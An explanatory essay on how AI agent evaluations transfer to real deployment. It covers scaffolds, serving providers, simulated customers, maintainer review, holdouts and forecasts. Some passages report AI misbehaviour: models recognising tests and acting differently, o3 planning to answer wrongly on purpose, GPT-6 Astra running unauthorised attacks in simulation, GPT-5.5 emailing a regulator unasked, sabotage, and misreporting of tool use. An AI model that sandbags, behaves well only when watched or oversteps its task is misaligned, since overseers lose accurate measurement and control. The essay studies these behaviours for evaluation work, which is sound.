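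Developers' machines often have a language server too, a program that points out mistakes as code is written. An agent that gets this feedback can correct an error at once, while one without it may not discover the error until much later. If the product includes a language server and the evaluation doesn't, the score is probably too low.

### The provider serving the model

The same open model can score differently depending on which company serves it. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, kept everything else constant, and found differences for every model. Some providers returned empty or incomplete answers, and some imposed a lower length limit than they advertised. In one case, the reasoning-effort setting was lost between an intermediary service and Amazon Bedrock, so the model scored the same at low, medium and high effort. Such faults affected newer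 models more than established ones.

Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do in its published evaluations. Part of the difference therefore reflects the reliability of the service rather than the quality of the answers. Whether these failures should count depends on the product. If the company's software will give up after three failed requests, its customers will experience the failures too.

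The interface through which software calls a model can also affect its score. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and a widely used standard one, and OpenAI reported a difference of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified. Both figures come from the model's developer and favour the interface that developer recommends.

To catch such faults before the main evaluation, the engineers can send the same few hundred requests to both the developer's service and the reseller's, then look for errors, empty replies and answers that stop mid-sentence.

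### When the outcome is safety

The configuration also affects safety measurements. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis in advance, although some details changed later.

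| Configuration | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers the question | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second copy of the model reviews the answer | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | Separate calls handle parts of the question, and a final call combines them | 68.6% |

The differences for ReAct and the critic were within the two-point margin that Gringras had defined in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

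Much of that drop may have little to do with safety. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the calls that handled the parts usually didn't receive the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. Adding the options also changed the instructions in other ways, so the recovery doesn't isolate the effect of the missing options.

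The averages hide large differences in how scaffolds affect individual models. On sycophancy, map-reduce raised the average score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4 rose by 18.8 on the same questions.

The critic's small overall effect also hides a trade-off. On bias questions, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage didn't contain the answer, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when it did. A company that adds a critic to make its product safer could therefore make the product less useful.

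These scaffolds were simpler than finished products, and a configuration error limited their answers to 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048. Opus 4.6 also built most of the software that tested it, but excluding Opus, the drop under map-reduce was still 5.6 points. The exact effects probably won't carry over to other scaffolds, but the opposite results for Opus and Llama are good evidence that a safety score for a bare model can't replace a test of the deployed system.

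### Testing what a model could do at most

Evaluators sometimes deliberately use a configuration that differs from the product's. They may switch off safeguards, raise the token budget or allow many attempts to find out what the model could do if someone got round its restrictions. Matching the product's settings would defeat the purpose of such a test.

In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations with its safeguards switched off. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI's result is evidence about what the model can do and may attempt. It doesn't show how often the public product would behave this way, and a low rate in the product wouldn't refute it.

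Such a result, which evaluators often call an upper bound, is one only for the settings they tried. The model might achieve more with a better scaffold or a larger budget. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI made this point about a later test, saying that its results showed the models' minimum capabilities, not their limits. Although a success proves that the model can do the task under the tested conditions, a failure may only mean that the evaluators didn't find the right settings.

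Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error made that later test more generous than AISI had intended, by giving the models extra access at the start. The results therefore apply to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. AISI plans a separate test of attackers who start outside it.

The company could use a generous test to decide whether to continue the project. Suppose the engineers allow ten million tokens and five attempts per ticket, and count a ticket as fixed if any attempt succeeds. If the agent fixes only 40% of tickets, the managers have good reason to stop unless a much better model or scaffold becomes available. If it fixes 75%, they know there is room to improve the product, but they still don't know whether the agent will fix 60% of tickets in one attempt with a million tokens.

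The safeguards should stay on when testing that claim. A customer's report about a login page that accepts blank passwords looks a little like a request for help breaking into an account, and if a safeguard wrongly blocks it, the bug goes unfixed.

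## Matching the users, tasks and quality standards of real work

The company's agent passes 55% of trials on the 40 fresh tasks when it runs in the product's scaffold with the product's token budget. The software now matches deployment, but the tasks still differ from real work. They come from open-source developers' bug reports, whereas a customer may send two vague lines. In real work, the company's engineers will also have to maintain whatever the agent writes. The agent may also notice that it is being tested.

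### When a language model plays the customer

If the product lets the agent ask customers questions, someone or something has to answer them during the evaluation. Benchmarks such as τ-bench usually use a second language model, because it is cheap and always available. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these simulated users stand in for people.

They first changed only the model that played the customer on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. Averaged over three runs, an agent built on GPT-4o passed 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the benchmark in training, so the gap of almost 9 points may not come entirely from how it plays a customer. Still, running the benchmark many times with one simulated customer would not have revealed the gap.

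Next they recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth. Each person played the customer in four of 18 tasks, with the same agent and the same automatic grading. Three tasks came from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five trials with a simulated customer the agent had passed, from 0 to 5.

The agent passed 45.2% of the time with American participants, close to its 50% with the simulated customer. But within a level, the two rates differed by 15.1 points on average. With people, the agent passed 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed three times out of five.

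Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. An agent that can do a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so the hardest level probably includes some tasks that the agent can sometimes do but failed all five times by chance. The same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated scores. Rerunning the simulator after sorting the tasks would have removed this effect.

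The differences between dialect groups are harder to attribute to the tasks, because all the groups drew from the same set. The agent's pass rate was 50.6% with white participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI (p < 0.001). Results with the simulated customer also matched the second group's results less closely, with an average error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the first. Differences between countries weren't statistically significant.

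Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with the simulator. This makes the human results less realistic than they look, because the participants were acting out written instructions, whereas real customers know what they want, even if they explain it badly. GPT-4o is also far weaker than current agents, which may cope better with unclear requests.

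The company can run a similar check by replacing the simulated customer with people and keeping the agent and grader the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses this design on 165 τ-bench tasks. With three simulated and three human conversations on each of the 40 fresh tasks, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 points, as in the company's scaffold experiment. The participants should be customers, since engineers know which details a bug report needs.

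If the simulator's results differ from those of real people, the engineers can adjust its instructions, but they have to check the new version against people too. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, its results moved closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants but further from those of Nigerians.

### How benchmark tasks differ from customers' tickets

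*SWE-bench* (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept 2,294. It kept only merged changes that resolved a reported issue, came with tests, and had code that installed properly. When OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified from this benchmark, engineers also removed vague issues and overly strict tests, according to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026). *SWE-Bench++* (2025), a system that generates such tasks automatically, has similar filters and also requires an established project with more than 10,000 lines of code.

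These filters make sense for a benchmark that software has to grade, but they leave out vague reports, bugs nobody managed to fix, and complaints that turned out not to be bugs. The tasks that remain can also be short. In the part of SWE-bench Verified that METR (2026) studied, the original fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the harder set METR had used before.

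The company's tasks went through much the same selection, since each needed a published fix and a set of tests. To see how much this matters, the engineers can draw 100 tickets at random from everything customers filed last quarter. They should include tickets that support staff closed without a fix, because a sample of resolved tickets would repeat the benchmark's selection. Two engineers then label the tickets and the fresh tasks in the same way, with (invented) results like these:

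| Property | How the engineers judge it | Fresh tasks | Customers' tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Median time an engineer would need | 40 minutes | 3 hours |
| Ambiguity | The two engineers disagree about what the fix should do | 5% | 30% |
| Missing context | The report lacks something needed to reproduce the bug | 10% | 45% |
| Cost of error | A wrong fix could corrupt a customer's accounts | 0% | 20% |

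Only two of the 40 fresh tasks are ambiguous, so the evaluation provides almost no evidence about the 30% of tickets that are ambiguous. If the agent fixes 55% of the clear tickets, its overall rate could be anywhere from about 39% (0.7 × 55%), if it fixes none of the ambiguous ones, to about 69%, if it fixes them all. The managers' threshold of 60% lies inside that range, so the engineers have to add ambiguous tasks. They can then reweight the results to match the mix of tickets.

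Evaluators should leave ambiguous tasks as they are, because the agent will have to deal with tasks like them in real work. For example, a ticket may not say which version of the software the customer has. A good response may be to ask the customer, so the grading rule has to allow it.

The severity of errors matters because a pass rate gives every failure the same weight. Suppose a company loses half an hour to a wrong fix on an ordinary ticket and eight hours to one on a ticket that affects customers' accounts. Out of 100 tickets, one agent fails 40 ordinary ones and 5 that affect accounts, so the company loses 60 hours. Another agent fails 25 ordinary ones and 15 that affect accounts, so the company loses 132.5 hours. The second agent has the higher pass rate, 60% against 55%, but its mistakes waste more than twice as much time.

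### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

When the engineers graded patches by hand, they checked only whether each one fixed the bug without breaking anything. Maintainers also need to be able to read a patch, and it should follow the project's conventions.

Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR measured how much difference this makes. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

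They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Whitfill and colleagues therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. On average, the merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score with this adjustment and 35 points below without it.

These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and that the maintainers would have merged patches for about 23%. The maintainers rejected roughly 60% of the patches that passed, or a little over 40% after the adjustment, which METR describes as about half. Some patches had poor style, some broke unrelated code, and some didn't fix the reported problem.

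The human baseline comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. Over that range the adjusted gap would be between 16 and 30 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact baseline. METR also reports that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores from one model to the next, but this is much less certain, because the difference in trend was small and not statistically significant among models that were the best available when they came out.

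The gap may not reflect a limit on what the models can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions about a project's conventions might also help. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind current ones, so the company shouldn't apply the 24 points to its own agent.

The company can repeat the design instead. Suppose its reviewers see 60 of the agent's passing patches mixed with 30 that its own engineers wrote and merged. They accept 27 of the agent's (45%) and 24 of the engineers' (80%), so the agent's acceptance rate is 56% of the engineers' (0.45/0.80). But if the same reviewers will also handle the agent's patches in the product, the managers need the unadjusted 45%. The agent passes the tests in 55% of trials and reviewers accept 45% of those patches, so about 25% of trials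 produce a patch that they would merge unchanged.

Reviewers shouldn't know who wrote each patch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which an author's previous contact with a project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a finding that projects merged most pull requests written with Claude Code, but nearly half only after revision. A patch that needs five minutes of editing is still useful, so reviewers should record how long each one would take to repair.

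Another study that *Merged, Not Measured* cites looked at 1,210 merged bug fixes and found that merging was a poor guide to the code's later quality. The engineers could therefore check after a few months how many accepted fixes had caused new tickets.

### Research that ran but didn't answer the question

The gap between completing the technical work and meeting an expert's standard can be wider on open-ended tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took one research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to run experiments and write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, with $3,000 of credit for model calls and a separate budget for specialised processors. The agent couldn't look up the original findings, which weren't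 online. The original researchers then reviewed its paper.

The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The organisers fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas but dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. They then presented weak negative results as findings. Automated reviews had pointed out many of the same faults, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their credit for model calls unspent.

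A grader that checked only whether the experiments ran would have given these agents high marks. But two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail at research, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Unlike METR, Kirgis and colleagues had no human baseline from the same reviewers, which matters because conference reviewing is inconsistent. They cite experiments in which a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers NeurIPS accepted. Still, scores of 1 and 2 are less likely than a narrow rejection to be bad luck. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, had many of the same failings, so the first scaffold was probably not the main cause.

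The company can use the same method on a smaller scale by giving the agent a difficult ticket that its engineers have just finished, with their solution removed from the environment. It can then ask those engineers to review the result, because they already know which easy-looking fixes don't work.

### When the agent recognises a test

An agent may recognise a test from an invented customer name or an unusually tidy project. If it is more careful during tests, the evaluation makes it look safer than it is.

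Suppose the company's agent runs an unapproved script on a customer's live database in 1% of the trials it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real work. It recognises 90% of the evaluation's trials as tests and mistakes 5% of real tickets for tests. The two rates of dangerous behaviour are then

evaluation: 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 10% = 1.9%

deployment: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%.

Increasing the number of independent trials from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the evaluation's margin of error from about 0.8 to about 0.3 percentage points. The extra trials narrow the interval around 1.9%, the agent's rate in this test, but don't bring the estimate closer to 9.6%.

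Evaluators can check whether an agent recognises a test by searching its written reasoning for statements that it is being tested, or by asking it afterwards. The two methods can show opposite trends. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's tests of two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and version 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate at which they mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who only searched the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

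Spontaneous mentions are therefore a lower bound. Asking the model probably gives a figure closer to an upper bound, because the question may prompt a suspicion the model didn't have while working.

It would be better to detect inside the model whether it recognises an evaluation, but Donnelly and colleagues found that current methods aren't reliable enough. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a § sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. The sign itself worked poorly on agent tasks, appearing in at most 6.3% of runs on the two agent benchmarks they used, even when the instructions stated that the task was an evaluation.

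### Does recognition change behaviour?

To show that a model acts differently when it suspects it is being tested, researchers have to change how strongly it suspects this and then measure what it does, because a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, ran an early experiment of this kind. According to Donnelly and colleagues, adding thoughts about being evaluated to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model took covert actions. Kirgis and colleagues cite an example from the same study in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because too good a result would count against it. A model that recognises an evaluation could therefore score too low on ability as well as too well on safety.

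Other results are mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which changing how aware models were of being tested shifted their safety behaviour in different directions, depending on the model. In another study, from 2026, adding or removing thoughts about being tested had little or no effect on open models' answers.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried to make the test itself more realistic. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation, plays the user and the computer environment, and tries to get the model under test to behave badly. In their version, the auditor drafted several options for each move and revised them using criticism from a copy of the model under test. The copy also chose the option it judged most realistic.

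In the recognition test, the model read a transcript of an audit beside one of a real conversation and chose the more realistic one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time. A separate judge rated how concerning the model's behaviour had been.

| Model | How often it picked the audit, before and after | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% to 26% | Rose |
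| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% to 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% to 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% to 6% | Fell |

The audits became more realistic for all four models, though none came close to 50%. The revisions also changed what happened in the audits, so the changes in behaviour can't be put down to awareness of being tested alone, and they don't establish that three of the models had been hiding bad behaviour. Harmful requests became subtler and built up more gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with some of them after refusing the blunter versions. GPT-5.5 had scored badly at first largely because it took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the revised audits no longer gave it a reason to.

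A second technique is easier to interpret because it changed the software around the model but kept the scenarios. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran each model inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code. Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 21% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.5 picked it 3% of the time, up from 0.1%. The gains for three other models weren't statistically significant. Explicit mentions of testing stayed about the same. Most concerning-behaviour scores changed only slightly, although Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 0.31 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

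More realism can also make a model look better. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work on Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage almost to zero. Because that work changed both, realism may not explain the whole reduction.

There is good evidence, then, that models can recognise many tests, but much less agreement about how far this changes what they do. The company can test its own agent by running the same tickets in two versions. One has obvious signs of a test, such as invented customer names and a folder called "eval", and the other has the details of a real ticket. The engineers then compare both recognition and behaviour:

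- If recognition falls and behaviour changes, the original score was probably a poor guide to deployment.
- If recognition falls and behaviour stays the same, awareness probably matters little for these tasks, within the experiment's margin of error.
- If recognition doesn't fall, the experiment can't settle the question, whatever happens to behaviour.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is not always a problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the evaluation and deployment contain the same kinds of task, the tasks themselves should raise suspicion about equally often in both. A strange but genuine customer ticket can therefore stay in the evaluation, even if the agent takes it for a test.

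An evaluation that uses genuine tickets can still be unrealistic if a model invents the rest of the environment. Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. With either of their techniques alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still judged the audit more realistic less than 20% of the time. The company can avoid this problem by replaying past tickets in a copy of the product, with tools that actually run and the code as it was when the customer wrote in.

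## Testing whether a result transfers

The company's agent passes 55% of trials on the 40 fresh tasks in the product's scaffold, or about 47% after the engineers redo the correction for grader errors. They could keep adjusting this figure for vague tickets and missing context, but each adjustment would add another assumption about real work. A transfer test checks the assumptions together. The engineers predict how often the agent will fix real tickets, then have it try some.

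The test has five steps:

1. Write down the predicted success rate, its margin of error, and how large a miss would matter.
2. Draw new cases from the target setting, either at random or in order of arrival, and keep the awkward ones.
3. Run the configuration that the company will deploy.
4. Ask people who don't know the prediction to grade the work, using the definition of success that the prediction used.
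5. Calculate the difference between the predicted and actual rates, with an interval.

The managers have to make their prediction before they see the result, because almost any result seems foreseeable afterwards. They also decide in advance that a prediction off by more than ten points would change their plans. The result transfers if the whole interval for the difference lies within ten points of zero, and doesn't transfer if the whole interval lies beyond ten points. Any other interval is inconclusive. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish transfer, because a small enough test will fail to detect almost any difference.

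### Cheap tests and expensive ones

The engineers can choose from several tests, listed here roughly from the cheapest and weakest to the most expensive and strongest:

| Test | What the engineers do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks | Run newer tasks from the same source | Whether customers' tickets are different |
| Changed scaffold | Run the same tasks in another scaffold | Whether other tasks give the same result |
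| Replayed work | Run past tickets in a copy of the product | How customers will behave once they use the agent |
| Supervised pilot | Let the agent work on new tickets, and check every patch before a customer gets it | What would have happened without the agent |
| Randomised trial | Handle some tickets with the agent and others without it, chosen at random | Whether the result holds for later versions or other companies |

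A bad result on an inexpensive test can make an expensive one unnecessary. If the agent had failed nearly all the fresh tasks, a pilot would have wasted engineers' time. A good result is less useful, because new tasks from the same source may share the old ones' faults.

NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, gives a model the whole novel and asks every question about it at once, whereas a reader would normally ask one question at a time. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with software that retrieves only the relevant passages, and found the two about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much under the benchmark's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when questions came one at a time. New questions in the same format would also have understated retrieval's cost advantage, which replaying readers' actual questions would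 have revealed.

Replays also have a weakness, because people change how they write when they get a new system. The customers who wrote those past tickets expected an engineer to read them. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that, for this reason, a comparison on fixed prompts can favour one model while a live test favours the other. It gives a condition under which the two tests must agree, but checking it requires knowing how each model changes what users ask. If the company doesn't know that, it needs a live test.

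### What to hold out

To hold out a task is to keep it from the people building the agent until the final test. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out material should differ from what its developers have seen. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had a suitable holdout:

| Level | What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
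|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | More examples of exactly the same kind | Similar examples | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | The same task when conditions change | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Work in different domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 had one, even though the count includes benchmarks whose designers merely said they intended to add it.

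The WebArena benchmark tests agents on copies of real websites. In 2024 its leading agent, STeP, completed 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the runner-up. STeP's developers had written procedures for the specific tasks in the benchmark. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, the agent added a fixed ending to the web address. This was reasonable for their purpose of combining known procedures, but the procedure would fail if the site changed its addresses. Repeating WebArena's tasks would not have revealed the problem. A redesigned site would have tested whether the agent could still do the same tasks, and a new site would have tested whether it could browse the web in general.

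The company's claim is task-specific. The agent has to fix bugs in one product, but the product and the customers' problems will change. The engineers should therefore hold out tickets from a later period, ideally from customers whose tickets they haven't studied. Holding out a random fifth of the tickets would be a weaker test, because several customers may report the same bug, and the engineers may already have adjusted the agent to handle it after seeing another customer's ticket.

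The 40 fresh tasks are no longer a proper holdout either, because the engineers used them to compare scaffolds and budgets, even though the model never saw their fixes in training. When a team picks the best of several configurations, the winner's score tends to be a little too high, because it probably won partly by luck.

### Predicting the result for a different mix of tasks

The company's real tickets need bigger fixes than the fresh tasks do. About two thirds of the fresh tasks (27 of 40) need a small fix in one file, and the rest need changes to several files. The engineers' labels suggest that only 40% of last quarter's tickets need a small fix. After correction for grader errors, the agent succeeds on 60% of the fresh tasks that need a small fix and 20% of those that need changes to several files.

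Reweighting adjusts the prediction for the new mix:

predicted success = sum over task types of (success rate on the type × its share in the target setting).

For the company, this is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20%, or 36%. The different mix alone accounts for an 11-point drop from 47%.

The size of such an adjustment depends on how much success varies between types, and it can vary a lot. *AlphaEval* (2026) built agent tasks from the production requirements of companies that use agents in their main business. Average scores ranged from 62.0 out of 100 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. An average over all domains would badly mislead a company that needs an agent mostly for human resources. However, *AlphaEval* is an offline benchmark, so its scores are not evidence of how the agents performed in production.

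Reweighting works only if the success rate within each type is the same in both settings. Causal inference researchers call the general problem transportability. In *External Validity* (2015), Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim use causal diagrams to determine when a result from one population can be carried over to another. A diagram for the company would mark everything that differs between the fresh tasks and the tickets. If those differences affect success only by changing the mix of small and multi-file fixes, reweighting by size is enough.

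That is doubtful here, because customers' tickets are ambiguous much more often than the fresh tasks, and a vague ticket can be hard to resolve even if the fix is one line. The engineers could reweight by size and ambiguity together, but only two of the fresh tasks are ambiguous, so at least one of the four combinations would have at most one task. Until they add more ambiguous tasks, they should treat 36% as probably too high.

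The engineers also have to define the types by what a ticket requires, not by what the agent does. Suppose they counted a fix as small whenever the agent changed a single file. If a ticket required changes to five files and the agent changed only one, they would record a failed small fix instead of a failed multi-file fix. The success rates by type would then partly reflect how the agent fails, which may differ between the two settings.

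### The company's pilot

The engineers record their prediction of 36% and let the agent attempt the next 100 tickets, once each. It fixes 22% of them (95% interval 15% to 31%), which is 14 points below the prediction.

The difference has two sources of random error, the prediction and the pilot. The variance of a fresh task's ten-trial average is about 0.15 within each type, and correcting for grader errors divides the standard error by 0.75, as before. The standard error of the prediction is therefore

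√(0.15 × (0.4²/27 + 0.6²/13)) / 0.75 = 9.5 points.

The pilot's is √(0.22 × 0.78/100), or 4.1 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 10.3 points. (Uncertainty about the tests' error rates would add about another point.) The table shows what would happen to the interval if the difference stayed at 14 points and the engineers enlarged one part of the test:

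| Design | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40 fresh tasks, ten trials each, 100 tickets | 10.3 points | −6 to 34 |
| The same with unlimited trials | 10.2 | −6 to 34 |
| The same with 400 tickets | 9.7 | −5 to 33 |
| 400 fresh tasks, ten trials each, 100 tickets | 5.1 | 4 to 24 |

The test as run is inconclusive. The agent may have done as well as predicted, or the prediction may have been more than 30 points too high. More trials would barely help, and a pilot four times as large wouldn't help much either. With 400 fresh tasks, the engineers could conclude that the prediction was too high, but not that it was more than ten points too high, which is the margin the managers care about.

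The 13 multi-file tasks contribute over 80% of the prediction's variance, because they are few and represent most of the real tickets. If the engineers can add only 40 tasks, all 40 should be multi-file. That would cut the standard error of the difference to about 7 points, compared with 8 if they kept the old mix.

The managers don't have to wait for any of this. They wanted to know whether the agent would fix at least 60% of customers' tickets, and the upper end of the pilot's interval is 31%. The pilot rules that out for tickets like these, but it can't settle whether the evaluation predicts real work to within ten percentage points.

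Breaking the results down by ticket type can help explain the shortfall. Suppose 40 of the 100 tickets needed small fixes, and the agent fixed 16 of those (40%) and 6 of the other 60 (10%). The mix of tickets was as expected, so the shortfall comes from lower success rates within both types. Neither drop is statistically clear with so few cases, but the engineers can read the transcripts of failed small fixes to see whether the tickets were vague or the agent had trouble with Windows commands.

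If the agent had fixed 36 tickets, that would have supported using the same method to forecast results on similar tickets, but it would not have shown that every part of the evaluation was sound. A test environment that is too generous can hide the effect of a grader that is too strict, and the two errors may not cancel for the next agent.

### Forecasts from replayed conversations

OpenAI has tested forecasts of this kind on ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, they graded its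 real conversations in the same way.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the production figures, though the predictions included a software improvement made after the release. In 13 categories, the real rate changed by at least half and the researchers could compare replays with OpenAI's usual tests, which are built from prompts that had caused trouble before. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these categories, and the usual tests did so in 7.

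Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. A tougher test compares the replays with a simple guess that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. The replays beat that guess in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but on the preregistered measure they were no better on average (p = 0.66). They did better in categories where the rate changed a lot. Tests of a forecast should include a simple guess like this for comparison.

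The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining gap between the replay and production had to come from the test environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without the environment's faults, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

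The company can use this method by rerunning the pilot's 100 tickets in its evaluation harness, with the fixes removed. If the agent fixes about 36% of them, the harness is probably easier than the product. If it fixes about 22%, the harness is probably fine, and the tickets are harder than the fresh tasks in some way that reweighting missed.

These forecasts were for single chat replies, which are much easier to replay than a long coding task. An agent may take a different path from the original one and need files or network responses that nobody recorded. Williams and colleagues used a language model to generate the missing tool responses in OpenAI's internal coding sessions, then had another model try to tell the simulated continuation from the real one. With the basic simulator, that model labelled the simulation as real 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session,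 the code, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, a simulation that is hard to distinguish from a real session may still give the wrong success rate.

Cursor, which makes a coding editor, builds its internal benchmark from its own engineers' sessions and combines it with online evaluation. Cursor reports that this benchmark matches developers' real outcomes better than public benchmarks do. This is the vendor's own account, and its engineers may not use the editor the way its customers do.

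### Predicting a ranking or a score

A transfer test can also use one set of benchmarks to predict results on another. Hardy and colleagues, whose reliability estimates showed how much rankings depend on the scaffold, estimated each model's general ability from the leaderboard's nine benchmarks. They then compared the resulting ranking with results on four outside benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Verified. If one of the nine overlapped with an outside benchmark, they left it out of the estimate.

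Hardy and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.789 for their estimates and 0.463 for a plain average of the models' scores. If there are no ties, about 89% and 73% of pairs of models were in the same order. The estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons had only six or seven models, and none of the four differences was statistically clear. Hardy and colleagues describe the results as evidence of predictive validity on other benchmarks, not of validity in deployment.

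Rankings usually transfer better than scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared six ways of selecting tasks on eight agent benchmarks, and predictions of agents' ranks held up better than predictions of their scores. On Online-Mind2Web, the correlation between predicted and actual ranks stayed above 0.90 even in a test where the predicted scores were less accurate than predicting the average score for every agent.

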